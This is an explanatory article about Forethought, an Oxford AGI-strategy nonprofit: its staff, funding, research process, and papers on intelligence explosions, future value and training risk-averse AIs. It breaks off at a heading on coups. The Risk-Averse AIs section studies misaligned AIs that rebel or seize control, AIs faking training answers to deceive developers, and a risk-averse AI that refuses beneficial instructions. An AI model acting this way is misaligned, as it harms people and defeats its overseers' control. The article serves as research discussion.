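# Forethought Research and careers for philosophers in AGI strategy

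## What is Forethought, and how does it work?

Forethought is a small research nonprofit in Oxford, England, that studies how society should handle the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. Its founders are the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Tom Davidson, and Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who run the organisation. They started it in mid-2024 and launched it publicly in March 2025. The staff write reports, mostly for people at AI companies, think tanks and governments. Typical subjects are how fast AI could improve once it does its own research, how a small group might use AI to seize power, and what rights an AI system might one day deserve.

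Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all of that work. Forethought's researchers think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AGI could take over improving AI, and the improved AI could then do that work even better. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for the very fast progress that would result. In Forethought's *About us*, the staff predict "a century's worth of progress compressed into years" once AI can substitute for human researchers. When Forethought launched, its founders thought AI would most probably take over the bulk of AI research about two to eight years later.

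Much research on the dangers of advanced AI deals with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Forethought's founders judged that problems outside alignment got too little attention. Even if every AI system did exactly what its developers wanted, somebody would still have to decide who may command an automated army, what to do about new weapons, and how to divide the resources of space. Work on such decisions is part of AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about advanced AI, and in what order. Forethought's staff more often call their own work macrostrategy, meaning research into which large problems and plans matter most for humanity's long-run future.

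### Origins

Forethought started as a set of shared documents. The founders ran seminars to test the ideas in them, and the seminars turned into an organisation. It published papers before its public launch. Rose Hadshar's staff biography lists one from December 2024, written with Davidson, on whether there should be just one Western AGI project. At launch, Forethought released *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, and the team planned to release work from its backlog every few days over the following weeks.

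MacAskill came from a post in moral philosophy at Oxford and had co-founded several institutions of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Dalton had led one of those institutions, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Davidson had written reports for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, on when advanced AI might arrive, and had worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Sidhu-Brar had worked in operations, handling finance, hiring and office work for AI safety research.

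The name causes confusion because MacAskill had used it before. In 2018 he founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* describes as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of its main subjects was longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It closed in 2024. The newer body, which some people call Forethought Research to keep the two apart, has a different team and a narrower subject, a transition that its founders expect within years. But the founders built on the old foundation's legal and administrative structure to get started, and they kept the name because they could not find another they liked better.

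They modelled Forethought on two groups that no longer exist. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at Oxford until the university closed it in April 2024, had made macrostrategy a recognisable line of work. Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team had written long reports on AI timelines and related questions before the grant-maker merged it into another team. Forethought followed both groups in focusing on the biggest questions and in preferring a small core of strong researchers to a large staff. Davidson came to Forethought from the Open Philanthropy team, and Hadshar and Moorhouse had both worked at the institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, calls Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to the two groups in a testimonial on *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought's funding page on the grant-making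 site Manifund.

### The team, and how many of them are philosophers

In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)* (October 2025), the researcher Lizka Vaintrob counted nine people at Forethought, six of them researchers. She guessed that perhaps 50 people worldwide gave this kind of work a significant share of their attention. On that estimate, Forethought makes up a good part of the field despite being tiny.

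A year later Forethought listed thirteen people, nine of them in research posts. Davidson and MacAskill are senior research fellows. Mia Taylor, James Tillman, Hazel Browne, Zach Stein-Perlman and Avi Parrack are research fellows, and Hadshar and John Bridge are researchers. The total changes from month to month. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager*, a job notice from the summer of 2026, gave a staff of fifteen. Another, undated version of the staff page lists fourteen people, including Linch Zhang, another research fellow, but not Parrack.

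Two well-known researchers, Moorhouse and Vaintrob, still had researcher pages in spring 2026 but are not on the October list. The reason is not public. Moorhouse, who co-wrote a paper that Forethought released on 30 October 2026, may not have left completely.

At least four of the nine trained in philosophy, counting joint degrees. MacAskill's biography describes him as a former associate professor of moral philosophy and the author of *What We Owe The Future*. Tillman has a master's degree in philosophy and used to be a software engineer. Davidson has a joint master's in physics and philosophy. Bridge studied politics and philosophy, then worked as a constitutional and international lawyer for the UK government. Of the others, Taylor trained in mathematics and computer science, Browne in mathematics and economics, and Parrack in physics. Hadshar's biography lists her jobs but not her degree,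 and Stein-Perlman's training is unclear, so the total could be five or six. Moorhouse, who has a philosophy degree from Cambridge, would have added one more.

Philosophy seems to have shaped how the team argues more than whom it hires. As far as these biographies show, only MacAskill has held an academic post in philosophy. But Lizka warned prospective applicants that people at Forethought "are really quite into philosophy", and listed analytic philosophy and economics-style modelling among the team's more common skills, ahead of machine learning or hands-on policy work.

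### How a piece of research gets made

Researchers usually choose their own questions. The team has a list of questions that many of them agree somebody should take up, and they regularly discuss which matter most, but Forethought's *Careers* promises researchers a lot of freedom over what they work on and how. Vaintrob, for example, pursues whatever seems important, and Dalton, who manages most of the researchers, speaks up if a project strays too far, though by October 2025 he had not had to. But Vaintrob spent the first months mostly on other people's suggestions, and afterwards still felt drawn to projects that colleagues would approve of.

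Researchers also work through ideas together. In a reply to Vaintrob's essay, a researcher who had been there six weeks said that two people often stand at a whiteboard and try to make sense of something that confuses them both. The whole team meets for a weekly seminar, where they might work through a puzzle on the whiteboard, all read and comment on the same unfinished draft at once, or discuss a topic with an outside researcher. There are also monthly research workshops and quarterly retreats.

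Someone reads and thinks, writes a fairly coherent document, collects comments, and then writes another. Seniority matters little in the comments. Lizka gives the example "This breakdown feels pretty fake to me", and notes that in many workplaces people would hesitate to write that on a senior colleague's draft. Outsiders comment too. Regular collaborators include the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith and researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group in California.

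Many pieces are published with more than one author. Of the twenty on Davidson's page, twelve have co-authors, some from outside Forethought. Vaintrob thought that joint projects and the timing of feedback could go more smoothly. One joint project, a rough comparison between this field and technical AI safety, went wrong partly because the collaborators had not agreed on what they were doing. A colleague replied that most collaborations had gone well and that even this one had led to a usable post.

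Forethought normally publishes the finished piece as a report on its own website, with a notice in its newsletter and perhaps a podcast episode. Academic papers are the exception, although Forethought offered help to staff who wanted to write them in *(Senior) Research Fellow*, a job notice from autumn 2025. This process is very different from academic philosophy, where a journal editor sends a manuscript to anonymous referees and can reject it on their advice. Forethought's reviewers are colleagues and invited guests, and the author may publish over their objections. This makes publishing faster, and Forethought counts more than 20 research papers in its first year. It also lets people write on subjects that few journals would consider. But quality control then depends entirely on people who already know and like one another's work.

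It therefore matters a good deal whether people in that circle really disagree. Officially, Forethought has no house views and is happy for staff to publish things their colleagues strongly reject. MacAskill, replying to Vaintrob's essay, worried that outsiders saw it as his personal organisation, and listed questions that divided the team, including the risk of AI takeover, whether moral claims are objectively true, whether to pause AI development, and whether people could make deals with AI systems. Those are serious disagreements, but several colleagues described a team that broadly agreed about the coming decades. One wrote of "a bit of an echo chamber". Vaintrob thought most of the work relied on a narrow cluster of assumptions about AI, partly borrowed from a few prominent safety researchers. Another member of staff agreed that the views were similar but denied that people had simply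 deferred.

The participants then discussed a test case, the view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend mainly on how people deploy it, so society has many chances to steer. One participant expected that hiring someone with assumptions so far from the team's would frustrate everybody, and suggested a week's visit instead. Vaintrob was inclined to rule out projects that assume AI will change little. Someone replied that there should be no such limit, because a sceptic might do excellent work on, say, space governance, or write up the case against the rest of the team's views. So "no house view" is accurate for most individual questions, but much less so for the premise that AI will transform society.

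Forethought's research covers a wide range of topics within that premise. Its *Our research* page listed 82 pieces by autumn 2026. Those from October and early November included *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, on how very capable AI systems should act when important aims conflict; *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*; and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, on whether America could slow its AI research without losing its lead over China. Forethought's newsletter also carried *Single points of failure in military AI command* and *How long is the long reflection?*, named after a proposed period in which humanity would think through its values before making irreversible choices.

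When Forethought launched, its founders meant to share ideas with specialists and leave direct work with policymakers to others. But by October 2025 they had hired Stefan Torges to help put its research into practice, and his work came to include dealing with AI companies and drafting legislation with think tanks. In 2026 they planned to pilot an incubation programme to recruit people to found new projects based on the research.

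### Money, and the donors without names

Two wealthy individuals provided Forethought's initial funding. At launch, this was enough to last until about March 2026, and the founders wanted another $1–2 million to hire staff and rely on more than two donors.

Forethought soon raised larger sums. In its Manifund appeal, from around the end of 2025, it reported receiving $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. Its *2025 Fundraiser* sets out two budgets for 2026: $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts, or $5.1 million for about 16. Both work out at a little under $320,000 per post, including programmes and overheads. Forethought asked for $3.9 million to fund the larger plan until June 2027. It already had enough to fund the smaller one until mid-December 2026, and it has presumably received more since, because it was advertising a permanent job in summer 2026.

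Most of the money has to come from private donors. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, have both evaluated Forethought and recommended it to others. But the work did not suit Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's grant-making. Dalton, answering a question about Forethought's November 2025 appeal, said he could not speak to the reasons. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who also distributes grants through Manifund, gave partly because of this funding gap. He said he had not engaged much with the papers himself and was relying on people he respected, so his grant and the two recommendations are less independent of one another than they might appear.

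At the launch, one reader asked why Forethought had not named its two original donors, given that it claimed to value transparency and that conflicts of interest are common in AI. Team members answered other questions in the same discussion, including one about the old foundation, but did not answer this one. Forethought has since said more about what kinds of donors it has than about who they are. It describes its funders as "private individuals". When someone asked in November 2025 about gifts from employees of AGI companies, Sidhu-Brar replied that Forethought was happy to accept them and was monitoring their share of the total.

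The reader's question matters more now than it did then, because Forethought's staff advise AI companies and write about how much power those companies should have. Recommendations from Longview and Coefficient are some evidence that the work is good, but they don't show whether a major donor owns shares in a company that the papers discuss. Nothing public suggests that any donor has influenced a conclusion, though readers cannot check this without knowing the donors' names.

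## What can philosophical argument add to AI strategy?

MacAskill wrote or co-wrote all three pieces discussed here, so they are a narrow sample of what philosophers do in AI strategy. But they vary a good deal, from an economic forecast with a philosophical argument in the middle to a piece of decision theory that ends with a proposal for training AI.

### Why not leave the other problems to superintelligence?

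*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. They reason that if alignment fails, AI takes over and nothing else matters, while if it succeeds, people can ask the aligned superintelligence to solve the rest. To reject this view, MacAskill and Moorhouse need to claim both that AI will bring many other problems in a short time and that some of those problems can't wait.

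The first claim rests on growth rates. Technological progress depends largely on research effort, and human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total effort would grow almost as fast as the AI workforce.

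Research effort has diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years, roughly doubling each year, to produce a century's worth of progress at the present rate in that decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI improving AI does not cause runaway feedback, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, effort would grow ten-million-fold, which in their model is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

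The argument is weakest on physical work, since adding researchers doesn't make a drug trial run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields like mathematics and computer science could advance quickly anyway, and that abundant AI labour would design far better experiments. But in a footnote they try a more pessimistic model, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold rise then speeds progress up only about thirteenfold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear". They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their argument about priorities would still hold if progress were slower, though it would be less urgent.

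To explain why speed matters, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 is squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The speed matters because not everything would accelerate equally. People would still think and negotiate at their usual pace, and many institutions would keep their old timetables.

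Leaving aside AI takeover, their list of challenges is long:

- new weapons, including engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals
- rulers or companies with automated armies, who no longer need human supporters
- regimes that make their values permanent, for instance by copying perfectly loyal AI systems
- AI systems that may or may not be conscious, and that have no agreed rights
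- a scramble for resources in space
- competition that rewards whoever takes the least care
- AI persuasion that misleads people, or makes them too suspicious to accept good arguments
- failure to share or use the new wealth
- developments that nobody has imagined yet

MacAskill and Moorhouse call these grand challenges and set a low threshold for them. A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between painless extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral, cooperative people. A long list is therefore unsurprising, and a problem's inclusion doesn't show that it matters as much as alignment.

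The plan to leave all this to aligned superintelligence works only if help arrives before the problem does, the useful options are still open by then, and the people in charge ask for advice and take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute each of these assumptions.

Some problems could arise before superintelligence. For example, a group could stage a coup with much less capable AI. This is probably easier than a takeover by AI alone, because the AI would have help from willing people with money and official positions. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

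Some opportunities are also temporary. The United States and China both have reason to agree to share power and resources while neither knows which of them will reach superintelligence first, because each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's total to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make that agreement. Rules can also become fixed early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood for nearly 60 years.

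Finally, people may not use good advice even when it exists. Procurement and secrecy rules keep civil servants from using the best models. Politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty, and they might choose AI advisers the same way.

The coup case is the most convincing, because it needs no forecast of what superintelligence can do. The American–Chinese deal is a weaker case, because a promise to share power means little if the winner can break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, but add that AI could help. That leaves part of the solution to later AI, which is the plan they were arguing against. They also accept that some work should wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology.

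A sceptic could accept all of this and still assign nearly every available researcher to alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that some early work is worth doing, but they don't estimate how much, or compare an extra person on space law with an extra person on alignment. MacAskill's confidence in early work is based partly on a single success, picked with hindsight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he recalled attending the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and said he had seen how much impact early foundational work on misalignment had.

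Acting on the argument would mean putting money and people into some fairly mundane work. Governments would rewrite procurement rules so that officials can use the best models. Lawyers would draft limits on claiming space resources, to take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins. Everyone concerned would agree in advance on a sign that it has begun, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work. A more contentious suggestion is to speed up algorithmic progress now, so that less remains for a sudden burst later.

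### Survival times flourishing

Some of these challenges, such as who owns the asteroids, might never kill anybody. Whether they deserve attention alongside extinction depends on how much better a surviving civilisation could be. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, compares the two with a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ survival × flourishing

Survival is the chance that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe. Flourishing is the value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale from 0 (no better than extinction) to 1 (about as good as the future could be).

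Suppose the probability of survival is 0.8 and flourishing is 0.1 out of a possible 1, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain raises it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making flourishing perfect raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

But the ratio of 36 compares closing each gap completely, which nobody can do. Closing a tenth of each gap gives the same ratio, a gain of 0.072 against 0.002. Money that would close a tenth of the survival gap should still go to survival if it would close less than one 360th of the flourishing gap. Preventing a pandemic is a fairly well-defined task, whereas making lasting improvements to civilisation isn't. MacAskill considers how tractable and neglected each problem is, as well as its scale, and concludes only that improving flourishing is of "comparable priority" to improving the odds of survival.

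Even that depends on flourishing being low. Many people would say that a rich, peaceful world without disease is already close to the best possible. If flourishing is 0.9, perfect survival adds 0.18 and perfect flourishing adds 0.08, so preventing extinction would add more than twice as much value. MacAskill replies that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that even common-sense utopias miss almost all of their potential.

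Whether this is right depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose a society scores 0.6 on each of five things that matter, such as how it treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space. If the scores multiply, the total is about 0.08. If they average, it is 0.6, and the 36 shrinks to less than 3. Multiplying looks reasonable if the society's comfort depends on billions of mistreated digital minds, since one great wrong can spoil the whole, but much less reasonable if its only fault is leaving distant galaxies empty. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement because it is about value.

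A narrow target would matter less if people tended to reach it anyway by arguing, learning and bargaining. MacAskill thinks bargaining helps. For example, a group that wants Earth left wild and a group that wants to settle other galaxies could both get most of what they want. But he doesn't expect society to converge on the best futures by default, and he thinks most futures would fall far short of them even with trade.

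An older argument for putting survival first is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of a good law or a fairer institution may fade over centuries. MacAskill replies that several plausible near-term events would have lasting effects, and the mechanisms that he and Moorhouse describe make this easier to believe. A regime could keep replacing its workforce with copies of one loyal AI, and a world government would have no rivals to force it to change. Settled star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could keep them. These examples support the claim that effects could last, but MacAskill also needs the effects to be predictable, which is harder to show. For example, a treaty dividing up space might secure a fair share for everyone, or it might make today's inequalities permanent.

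Another problem is how to aim at a narrow target without knowing where it is. A reader who finds the 0.1 and 0.9 views equally likely could average them to 0.5, which would leave four times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. But averaging assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both views, and philosophers who study moral uncertainty don't agree on how to compare the two.

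MacAskill's idea of viatopia offers a way to act without first settling what the ideal society is. A viatopia is a state of society that is very likely to lead to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People would aim for conditions under which their descendants could work out what is good and then do it, rather than design a utopia themselves. Presumably that means a low risk of catastrophe, no single group in control, and few irreversible choices made in a hurry. People who disagree about the ideal society could agree on much of this, but not all of it, because judging which conditions lead to a good future already requires some view of what is good. For example, someone who thinks moral truth comes from scripture may not share MacAskill's confidence in open-ended reflection.

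If the argument succeeds, a donor who funds only extinction prevention should move a substantial part of that money to work on concentrated power, the values of AI systems, and the rights of digital minds.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose an AI's utility is the square root of its resources. Offered 4 units for certain or a 10% chance of 100, it takes the 4, because their utility is 2 and the gamble's expected utility is only 1. An AI that maximises its expected resources gambles, because the gamble yields 10 units on average. Decision theorists call the second AI risk-neutral and the first risk-averse. Each extra unit is worth less to the risk-averse AI than the one before, so a vast prize is not much better to it than a modest one. The deal between America and China relied on governments having the same preference.

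In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), MacAskill and the philosopher Elliott Thornley propose that AI companies deliberately train AIs to be risk-averse, in case alignment fails. They imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it starts making paperclips openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it loses little by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work. But a risk-neutral AI would rebel unless it was offered more than half the universe, and it probably wouldn't believe such an offer.

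Square-root utility doesn't solve the problem. That AI would still want a quarter of the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely. So Thornley and MacAskill choose a utility function with a ceiling:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α at 0.01, having $500 is worth more than 99% as much to the AI as having everything. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of paying what they promise. If x is the payment in dollars, the AI will cooperate when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, so about $394 is enough. As a continuing wage, that comes to about ten cents a day. Even an AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would settle for around $1,000 a day, which is cheap for superintelligent labour.

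Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. An AI that has it doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and trainers can grade its choices without knowing how much it thinks it owns. A clever AI would also have trouble arguing itself out of it, because an agent with this kind of risk aversion that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes the whole set. An agent with another kind may do better by its own standards if it ignores risk when facing a long series of gambles. Thornley and MacAskill took this result from a technical debate about rational choice and put it to practical use.

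The proposal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. No sum will buy off an AI that thinks its rebellion has a 90% chance of succeeding and its employers have an 80% chance of keeping their promise. Payment can therefore protect people only while AI is strong enough to be dangerous but not yet confident of winning. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and want to use that time to pay AI systems to reveal hidden goals and help align their successors.

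An AI has reasons to doubt that people would keep such deals. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, and they or their users are likely to make fake offers. Society might also be unrecognisable by the time a payment is due many years from now. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying real money from the start to build a track record, and setting up channels where nobody makes fake offers. A charitable trust could be legally bound to pay, or the law could let AI systems own property and enforce contracts. Keeping the sums small also helps, because a promise of $394 is much more credible than a promise of half the universe.

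A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that paying AIs would remove the warning people might get from a failed rebellion, leaving only the rebellions that succeed. The reply was that an AI that takes money to prove it is misaligned gives a similar warning without the damage, though this works only if the AI takes the money.

The proposal also limits which goals a company can sensibly aim to give an AI, because its function gives almost no weight to large gains and enormous weight to large losses. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million risk of 2,000 red ones. If it cared about human welfare instead, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help everyone, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something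 worse. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this problem and advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with an AI that mainly follows instructions within fixed limits.

All of this assumes that training can produce the disposition. Trainers can offer an AI gambles over small sums but can't put the world at stake, so what it learns must carry over to stakes nobody can safely test. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk at low stakes. Thornley and MacAskill describe the preference as carrying over to astronomically high stakes "substantially (though imperfectly)".

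Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method on four larger models. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to behave as if it always had the description in front of it. On the standard test, which uses menus of gambles, these models did about as well as models trained on such menus. The researchers then changed the format, for example by placing the choice inside a longer task. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the alternatives. The two Gemma models showed no such advantage, and the larger one was too cautious on every borderline question. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate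 rewards.

Thornley is a co-author of both studies, so neither is an independent test of the idea. Some outside evidence that training changes attitudes to risk comes from *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), which studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. But general caution may not hold when an AI has a chance to take control of the world. A misaligned AI could also fake the right answers in training while waiting for a better opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can plan such a deception, but they admit that this is speculation. The evidence so far justifies more experiments, which is close to their request that companies measure how risk-averse their models are and start testing ways to change it.

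### The philosophical skills involved

Much of the philosophy in these pieces consists of finding premises that people relied on without noticing, such as those behind the plan to leave everything to superintelligence. Drawing distinctions matters just as much. By separating wanting resources from being willing to gamble for them, Thornley and MacAskill can describe an AI that has the wrong goals but is still fairly safe. *Better Futures* depends on a model of value simple enough for readers to see which number to dispute. The idea of viatopia depends on reasoning under moral uncertainty, where someone has to act before the moral question is settled. Philosophers learn to do these things, but here they also needed growth economics for the forecast and people who could train language models for the experiments.

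## How reliable is the research, and what has it changed?

Nobody can test by experiment whether viatopia is the right goal. Forecasts about AI are easier to check, because AI companies produce new evidence every few months. Some of Forethought's most technical work is a forecast about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving their own algorithms, without new chips or data centres.

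### Would AI research speed itself up?

Davidson and the researcher Daniel Eth set out the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined that AI had fully automated AI research and the amount of computing hardware then stayed fixed. Better software would get more research out of the same chips, and that research would improve the software again. But each improvement would be harder to find than the one before.

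Which effect wins depends on a number called r. Davidson defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Software has doubled, roughly speaking, when it needs half as much computing power for the same result.) If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last. The AI researchers are now twice as productive, so they finish it in about 0.71 times as long. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research and the same amount of time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research and twice as long. In general:

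time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r stayed at 2 for ever, infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first one. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. To forecast how big an explosion would be, a researcher has to estimate that limit as well as r.

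Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated that r would start at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

These probabilities are very sensitive to r. In the paper's terms, three years of progress is a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. After ten doublings, the next one takes about a third as long as the first if r is 1.2, but nearly six times as long if r is 0.8. The probabilities also depend on how fast software is improving at the start. Software has supplied only about half of recent AI progress, so with hardware fixed and r at 1, it would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years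 of progress in one.

On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, a critic objected that the paper didn't stress enough how crude its estimates were. The paper was 40 pages long, with a simulation and two economic models, and Davidson had described it as working out "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be. He agreed to remove the word "exactly" and defended the model, but accepted that his range for the ultimate limits of software was probably too narrow. He had estimated those limits mainly by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the guesses.

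Poor data is a more serious problem. Researchers usually estimate r like this:

r ≈ growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Both rates are hard to measure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the EA Forum, traces the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. The ranges of its estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all include 1, so the estimates can't show whether progress would accelerate.

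Measured efficiency can also mislead because some algorithms work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time. To illustrate with invented numbers, the design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A company that discovers the design and then builds a much bigger model will record the larger gain. During a software explosion, the company couldn't build a much bigger model because its hardware would be fixed.

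Davidson accepts that naive estimates of r are therefore too high, and suggests measuring the new algorithms at the old scale. In his worked example, this reduces one year's efficiency gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson thinks the real correction is much smaller, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. He is guessing about what companies do in private, though, and he asks them to publish the figures.

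Other corrections may go the opposite way. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, suggest in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress may come from better data, which earlier work mostly left out. They also think some analyses of a software explosion used estimates that were too conservative.

In a separate model, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli (2026) presents it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group GovAI. The paper distinguishes two kinds of improvement. AI systems can become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or they can do the tasks they already perform with less computing power. In the model, an explosion needs fast progress of both kinds. The first is probably fast enough, and the second is close to the threshold. Uncertainty about the rate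 of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Tadepalli's agreement with Davidson that an explosion is plausible is some evidence for that view, but both models depend on the same poorly measured trend.

Forethought's own researchers have also made the picture less dramatic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economics-style models imply. Progress could instead be faster than exponential without heading for infinity. Much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which earlier work had neglected.

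In October 2026, Forethought's *Humans Are Not Chinchillas* revisited the 2025 forecast. Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind used to work out the best balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. One estimate of how far software could improve applies the same relationship to brains, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman explains why he doubts that estimate in Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*. If he is right, the forecast of how far an intelligence explosion could go needs revising, but r could still be above 1 at the start.

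### What the METR report changed

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

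In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that are easy to confuse. He changed his mind a lot about the first, that full automation of AI research will come sooner. After analyzing the parts of the feedback loop, he changed his mind only moderately about the second, that progress will keep accelerating once automation is complete.

Better AI has to supply more research labour, and the evidence for this was much stronger than Davidson had expected. A broad index of AI ability had risen by about two years' worth of progress, but the amount of useful research labour had risen by far more than he would have predicted from that. The extra labour then has to increase total research effort, even though experiments also need computing power. Progress at Anthropic had doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra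 labour barely helps. This is still consistent with a milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that limited compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Finally, the effort has to produce better AI. Davidson raised his estimate of this stage a little because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

This breakdown is useful because it shows that sceptics can't simply deny the first stage. If they accept that progress has doubled but doubt that AI caused it, they have to believe that research effort is more productive than expected, or that hiring or computing power for experiments also jumped.

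In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson had seen a good chance that compute wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages. But after the METR report he called bottlenecks "still very plausible" and said "It could still go either way." In the version he posted on 12 November, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. By 18 November he had weakened this to say that it counted against only the most extreme of them, and had added that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

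Others drew bolder conclusions from the same report. Lifland and his co-authors, who include Kokotajlo, all now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away. Davidson's caution seems better supported, since the evidence comes from one company, has a wide margin of error, and is of little use for predicting what happens after full automation. But he gave no new figure for r or for the probability of an explosion, which will make it harder to tell later whether he was right.

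### AI-enabled coups

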